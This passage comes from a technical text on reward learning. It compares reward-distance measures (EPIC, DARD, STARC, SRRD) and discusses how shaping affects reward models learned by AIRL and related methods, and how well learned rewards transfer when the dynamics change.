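In the random environments described in the previous section, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for STARC with VAL, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. All three used the same norm, the root of the sum of squares. When both used the same norms, VAL did better than EPIC in 40 of 42 cases.

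Part of this advantage comes from the experiment giving every transition equal weight. Each action led to about five of the 32 states on average, so EPIC and DARD compared rewards mostly on transitions that almost never happen. When Skalse and colleagues weighted transitions by their probability, EPIC's correlation rose to 0.823 and DARD's to 0.831. This weighting is also closer to how Wulfe and colleagues use DARD. VAL's correlation stayed at 0.856 because its canonical form doesn't depend on the next state.

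VAL's correlation varied from 0.707 to 0.873 depending on the norms, and DARD reached 0.861 with its best combination. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that doesn't average over next states and so isn't a STARC distance. In these environments, then, measuring on likely transitions and choosing good norms helped about as much as removing redistribution.

In large environments, a program has to estimate the value function. It can train a neural network on sampled transitions to predict the fixed policy's returns, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues did this in *Reacher* and measured distances on a scale from 0 to 2.

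| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Same reward with random shaping | 0.897 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.257 |
| Random reward | 1.378 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.706 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute errors, which can only make it larger. That doesn't explain the last row, where the true distance is 2 and the estimate is too low. Independent errors in the two canonical forms would explain both rows, because they pull every distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards.

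VAL is sensitive to such errors because it subtracts large values to find a small advantage. In the running example, overestimating the value of B by 10% (4.4 instead of 4) changes the canonical reward for safe from −0.2 to +0.16. Short time steps make this worse, since a single action then has little effect on the total return.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating value functions can take nearly as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. Estimation is easier because the policy stays fixed, and several rewards can share the same recorded transitions, but each reward still needs its own value function.

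### When the data cover few transitions

Sometimes rewards are known only for a fixed set of recorded transitions. A program that estimates EPIC may then add up the available rewards but divide by the number there would be if none were missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this error with eight states, one action and a constant reward, to which they add random shaping. Shaping should not change the canonical reward. With every transition available, the canonical reward's standard deviation over 1,000 trials was 0, but it rose to 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and to 7.36 when 77% were.

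They propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which has eight terms in its canonical form instead of four:

R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',U,S₁) − R(s,U,S₂) − γR(S₃,U,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,U,S₅) − γR(S₂,U,S₆) + γR(S₃,U,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,U,S₅)]

U is a random action, and the six sets of states come from the data:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₅ those that follow S₁.
- S₂ contains the nonterminal states that follow s, and S₆ those that follow S₂.
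- S₃ contains every state in which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ every state in which one ends.

The first four terms resemble EPIC, but under shaping they still contain the average potentials of S₁ to S₄. The other four terms cancel these averages and introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, which also cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The first six terms use rewards for transitions from states to the states that follow them, which are the transitions most likely to be in the data. The last two also combine states that may not follow each other. However, S₃ includes S₂ and S₄ includes S₁, so some of the transitions these terms need should be available.

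Nyanhongo and colleagues support this design with bounds on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These bounds are weaker evidence than they look, because the remaining shaping can be as large as 2M in the worst case for all three measures. SRRD's bound is smaller because the proof divides this by more terms. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the measures may not perform in this order in practice.

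The experiments are more convincing. They used a 20-by-20 grid and a version of *Bouncing Balls*, and compared samples from a reward with samples from its shaped version, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, fewer than 10% of all transitions appeared in the data, and EPIC did barely better than comparing raw rewards. Dividing by the number of transitions found in the data improved all three methods when data were scarce, but SRRD remained best.

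They also tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward came from. A classifier gave each reward the most common label among its nearest neighbours. The 28 tests paired each of seven domains, including the game StarCraft II and hospital records, with each of four ways of obtaining rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 tests and than DARD in 24. With hand-written rewards, accuracy in StarCraft II was 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD, 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% for raw rewards. On the hospital records, it was 59.2% for SRRD, 57.3% for DARD, 56.5% for EPIC and 53.5% for raw rewards.

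SRRD removes only shaping, so it has the same difficulty with redistribution as DARD. It also loses its advantage when the rewards differ by more than shaping. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all the methods did about as badly as comparing raw rewards. They didn't test SRRD against STARC.

### Choosing a measure

If the dynamics may change in ways the designer can't list, EPIC is the safest choice. For example, the stored average has a STARC distance of 0 from the original reward while risky reaches C half the time, but a distance of 1 if that probability drops to 0.1, when the stored reward favours the wrong action. Its EPIC distance of 0.81 indicates that the two rewards may disagree under other dynamics. For a learned transition reward, though, a large EPIC distance may reflect only arbitrary values on impossible transitions, so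 it helps to check whether the rewards also disagree on possible ones.

If the designer can list the environments where the agent will work, computing a STARC distance in each is more informative. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing it with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used, even if the reward was learned elsewhere. Before relying on an estimate, the designer should compare the reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance between them is 0, so any nonzero result is error, and other estimates could be off by as much.

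DARD is most useful when a good one-step model is available, value functions are hard to estimate and the dynamics are close to deterministic. Redistribution matters little under near-deterministic dynamics because each action has only one likely next state. SRRD is better suited to a fixed set of recorded transitions.

EPIC, DARD and SRRD are better than STARC for judging recorded trajectories, even in a fixed environment, because they keep the rewards for different next states separate.

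## Choosing the arguments of a learned reward

A designer who trains a reward model on human feedback or an expert's behaviour has to choose whether the model takes as input only the state, the state and action, or the state, action and next state. With fewer inputs, fewer reward functions fit the same data. But the model can't represent the true reward if that reward depends on an input the designer left out.

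The choice of arguments is therefore an assumption about the true reward, as Skalse and colleagues note. Choosing R(s,a) rules out S'-redistribution but leaves some ambiguity, because a reward learned from an expert in one environment can still contain any expected shaping.

### When the feedback is already shaped

A learner may receive shaped rewards even if nobody adds a shaping term on purpose. People often reward progress towards a goal as well as success, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) note in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*.

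Suppose someone scores each step of the running example, and their scores match the shaped rewards of −2 when risky reaches B and 7 when it reaches C. A transition model can learn both numbers, but a state-action model can give risky only one. If it minimises squared error, it learns the average, 2.5, and is wrong by 4.5 on every risky step, however much data it gets. As shown earlier, storing this average can favour the wrong action when the dynamics change.

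A state-only model fails even if the dynamics stay the same. If the data contain safe and risky equally often, the model learns rewards of 0.5 for A, 4 for B and −4 for C from the shaped scores. Safe is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1 and risky only 0.5, so the agent chooses safe. From unshaped scores, the same model would learn 0.25 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. Risky would then be worth 4.75 and safe 3.85, so the agent would correctly choose risky.

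Whether a state-action reward is enough also depends on the kind of feedback. Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare two trajectories and usually prefer the one with the higher return, more reliably when the gap is larger. If they compare only complete trajectories that start in A, shaping lowers every return by 2, so the original state-action reward still explains their choices perfectly. If they also compare fragments of any length, down to a single step, their choices determine the reward for every possible transition, including the shaping, and a state-action model can again only approximate it.

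### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method that Fu and colleagues introduced, tries to separate the reward from the shaping during training. It gives each transition the score

f(s,a,s') = g + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is the reward the designer will keep and h is a potential to discard. A classifier turns the score into a probability that the transition came from the expert:

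D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's current policy chooses action a. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Train g and h so that D is high on the expert's transitions and low on the agent's.
3. Reward the agent with log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s).
4. Update the policy to increase this reward.

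The second term in step 3 is a bonus for acting randomly, and the method assumes that the expert earns the same bonus. When the agent's policy matches the expert's, the classifier can do no better than guess, so D is 0.5 everywhere. This requires exp(f) to equal the expert's probability of choosing action a.

In the running example, an expert with this bonus chooses risky 60% of the time and safe 40%. The scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51 for risky and −0.91 for safe. The gap of 0.4 is the difference between the two Q-values. In B and C, which have only one action each, the score is zero. As Kang emphasises, even perfect training recovers only the expert's action probabilities. An agent that used f as its reward would copy the expert, but would still prefer risky by 0.4 if risky stopped leading to C.

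To get a reward that transfers, AIRL has to split f correctly between g and h. If g can depend on the action, h can absorb the shaping but doesn't have to, because setting g = f and h = 0 also fits perfectly. If the dynamics are deterministic, any other h fits just as well, because g can change to compensate.

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward when its learned reward term, g, depended only on the state, but it learned a shaped advantage when g also depended on the action. After they changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward led to behaviour only slightly better than acting at random.

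### Why g depends only on the state

The proof that a state-only g works assumes deterministic dynamics and a true reward R(s). The expert's advantage is then R(s) + γV(s') − V(s), where V includes the bonus for randomness. Setting this equal to the score and collecting the terms in s' gives

γ[h(s') − V(s')] = R(s) − V(s) − g(s) + h(s).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on s', so h − V must be the same for every state that can follow s. If such overlaps link all the states, as described earlier, h − V is a constant c everywhere. Then g(s) = R(s) + (1 − γ)c, which is the true reward plus a constant.

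Kang lists four requirements: a state-only true reward, deterministic dynamics, data that cover a sufficiently linked set of states, and training that reaches the exact optimum. If any of them fails, the ambiguity can return. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the first two seldom hold in economics, where people's rewards usually depend on their actions.

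The method can fail when transitions are random, even if the true reward depends only on the state. In the earlier version of the running example that pays 0 in A, 4 in B and 5 in C, safe is worth 3.6 and risky 4.05, so the expert chooses risky 61% of the time. The step from A to B should therefore score −0.94 after safe and −0.49 after risky. With a state-only g, the score doesn't depend on the action, so no g and h can produce both numbers. Fu and colleagues suggest treating the score in such environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. That may work well enough in practice, but the proof no longer applies.

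They also state a converse, that a reward with the right optimal policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong, because adding a shaping term to R(s) gives a reward that depends on s' and still has the right optimal policies under all dynamics.

Their proof relies on a state-action reward with shaping stored in it. When two actions swap destinations, this reward favours the wrong action, much as the stored bonus for risky did earlier. A transition reward R(s,a,s') would still favour the right action after the swap, so the example doesn't count against rewards of that form.

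Restricting g to the state can also make imitation worse. On Half Cheetah, where the standard reward depends on the action, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action g and 892 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811. On the other three benchmarks, the drop in score was much smaller.

### The PointMaze test

The original experiments supported the state-only version. Fu and colleagues learned a reward in a maze, moved the wall, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Only AIRL with a state-only reward produced policies that consistently reached the goal. They also learned a reward on a four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward crawled forward and scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −59.

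Gleave and colleagues later repeated the maze test, called *PointMaze*, and got different results. In the table, "trained alongside" means the policy that AIRL updates while it learns the reward. The last two columns show results for new policies trained from scratch on the finished reward, averaged over nine runs.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside | New policy, original maze | New policy, changed maze |
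|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |

The state-only reward did slightly better than the state-action reward, but both failed badly, even in the original maze. Shaping alone can't explain the failure there, because a reward that differed from the true one only by expected shaping would have the same optimal policy in that maze. The rewards must have contained other errors, which restricting their arguments doesn't remove.

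Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were accurate on transitions made by the policies trained alongside them, but not on those made by a new policy that was still learning. Fu and colleagues had warned of this problem. As the agent improves, it stops making its early mistakes, and the reward model can lose what it learned about them. To reduce the effect, Fu and colleagues kept examples from the previous 20 rounds of training.

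We can't tell exactly why their test succeeded and the later one failed. They used a linear function for g, while Gleave and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers, which can go wrong in more ways away from the data. The two teams also used different training algorithms. A single unlucky run probably doesn't explain the failure, because Gleave and colleagues trained each version of AIRL five times and kept the best result.

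In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute poor transfer to the training algorithm. They recommend learning the reward with PPO, because it trains on fresh data from the current policy, and training the new policy with an algorithm that reuses old data. They report that this combination transfers much better. In *PointMaze*, though, PPO trained near-expert policies on the rewards learned from labels and preferences, so inefficient retraining was probably not the main problem.

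Zhang and colleagues also propose a weaker condition on the dynamics than linked states. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. Their condition is that the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, and they show that large random matrices almost always meet it. But the condition isn't sufficient. In a ring of three rooms where both actions move the agent to the next room, P − I has rank 2, as required, yet the expert behaves the same whatever reward each room gives. The linking condition correctly excludes this case, because no two rooms can follow the same room.

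### Removing the shaping after learning

A designer can also learn a full transition reward and simplify it afterwards, instead of restricting the model. Jenner and Gleave do this by searching for a potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible. One measure of simplicity is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are mostly zero. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next. The search needs only the learned reward's outputs, so the model can have any form.

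Applying the first measure to the five possible transitions of the running example gives this result:

| Transition | Shaped reward | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, safe | −1.5 | 0 |
| A to B, risky | −2 | −0.5 |
| A to C, risky | 7 | 1.3 |
| B to T | 4 | 0 |
| C to T | −4 | 0 |

The simplified reward makes the choice easy to read, because risky either loses 0.5 or gains 1.3 compared with safe. This reward also stays correct if the probability of reaching C changes. It differs from the original because moving a reward one step earlier multiplies it by 0.9, so the search tends to place rewards early.

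If the true reward has the form R(s,a) and only the feedback is shaped, a more direct method is to train a model of the form g(s,a) + h(s'), which can represent any potential-based shaping, and then use g(s,a) + h(s)/γ as the reward. In the running example, one perfect fit has h(C) = 9 and h = 0 elsewhere. The final rewards are −1.5 for safe, −2 for risky, 4 in B and −4 + 9/0.9 = 6 in C. This is the original reward with 2 subtracted from both actions in A, and it ranks them correctly whatever the probability of reaching C.

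Jenner and Gleave tested their method for simplifying rewards on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. When they added several kinds of shaping to this reward, including random shaping, the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned by AIRL or from preferences remained noisy. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, simplification made rewards learned from preferences clearer but didn't remove the noise. Shaped versions of the true reward had no such noise after simplification in the same task, so the noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards.

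This makes the method useful for checking a reward before anyone relies on it, because whatever remains complicated may be a mistake. But the method changes a learned reward only by shaping, so it doesn't correct mistakes. A reward that would fail under new dynamics still fails after simplification.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. In Kang's example of a bus maintenance model, the cost of replacing an engine is known, and the researcher infers the other costs from the operator's decisions.

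Suppose we know that the reward for risky in A is 0 and that the rewards in B and C are 4 and 6. Risky is then worth 4.5. The expert's choices show that safe is worth 0.4 less, or 4.1. B contributes 3.6 of that, so the reward for safe must be 0.5, which is correct.

Kang calls this assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the reward can explain. That is true in one environment, but the assumed rewards have to be right for the learned reward to transfer to another. If we assume that risky, B and C all have a reward of 0, the same choices imply a reward of −0.4 for safe. These rewards explain the expert's choices perfectly, but they make risky better than safe however rarely risky leads to C.

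### Demonstrations from several environments

Demonstrations from a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose we also watch the expert when risky reaches C with probability 0.1, and the expert chooses risky only 42% of the time. Risky was better by 0.4 before, and is now worse by 0.32. If the reward has the form R(s,a), this change of 0.72 must equal 0.9 × 0.4 times the difference between the rewards in C and B, so the reward in C is 2 higher than in B. The reward for safe is then 0.5 higher than for risky, and we can predict the right choice for any probability of reaching C.

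In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They prove that the worst-case loss across these environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

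The guarantee has several conditions:

- The true reward has the form R(s,a) and is a weighted sum of known features.
- The expert earns a bonus of known size for acting randomly and otherwise acts optimally. Departures from this add an error in proportion to how far the expert falls short.
- The learner can choose from a finite set of environments that share the same reward.

Unlike earlier results, the proof doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

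The experiments used small simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the loss in the worst of these, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Ten environments, all very different | Ten environments, some alike |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative environment each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |
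| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copying the expert there, even though the model had the correct signature. Varying the environment helped far more. The method in the top row skips the initial round through all environments, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The full method did slightly worse, at 2.9 and 13.6.

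In a separate maze test, the method often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. These were still informative because the expert wandered at random in them, which showed that all the non-goal squares gave the same reward.

Villin and colleagues also prove that if new environments depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, they can cause a loss that more demonstrations won't reduce. In the running example, the two sets of demonstrations show that the reward for C is 2 higher than for B, but they fit rewards of −4 for B and −2 for C as well as the true rewards of 4 and 6. If risky started leading straight to T, it would be worth 0. Safe is really worth 4.1, but an agent that had learned the negative rewards would value it at 0.5 − 3.6 = −3.1 and choose risky.

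Learning transition rewards requires demonstrations from still more environments, as the dimension counts showed. Direct feedback on individual steps avoids much of this difficulty because people can score the different outcomes of an action separately.

### Comparing the signatures

The table assumes that transitions are stochastic. It includes the form g(s,a) + h(s') because this is the smallest extension of R(s,a) that can represent all potential-based shaping.

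| Signature | What it can express | What it rules out | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) | How good it is to be in each state | Costs of actions, and shaping that helps choose between actions | The true reward depends only on the state, and the feedback isn't shaped |
| R(s') | How good it is to enter each state, including a terminal one | Costs of actions, and all shaping except constants | The task is to reach certain states |
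| R(s,a) | Costs of actions, and any ranking of policies in one fixed environment | Different rewards for different outcomes of the same action | The dynamics won't change, or the true reward ignores the outcome and the feedback isn't shaped |
| g(s,a) + h(s') | Any R(s,a) with any shaping | Outcomes whose relative value depends on the previous state or action | The true reward has the form R(s,a), but the feedback may be shaped |
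| R(s,s') | Distance travelled, and any R(s) with any shaping | Costs of actions that lead to the same state | The data don't record actions, or actions have no cost of their own |
| R(s,a,s') | Any reward on single transitions | Nothing, so it needs the most data | Outcomes matter in themselves, or a shaped reward has to survive a change in the dynamics |
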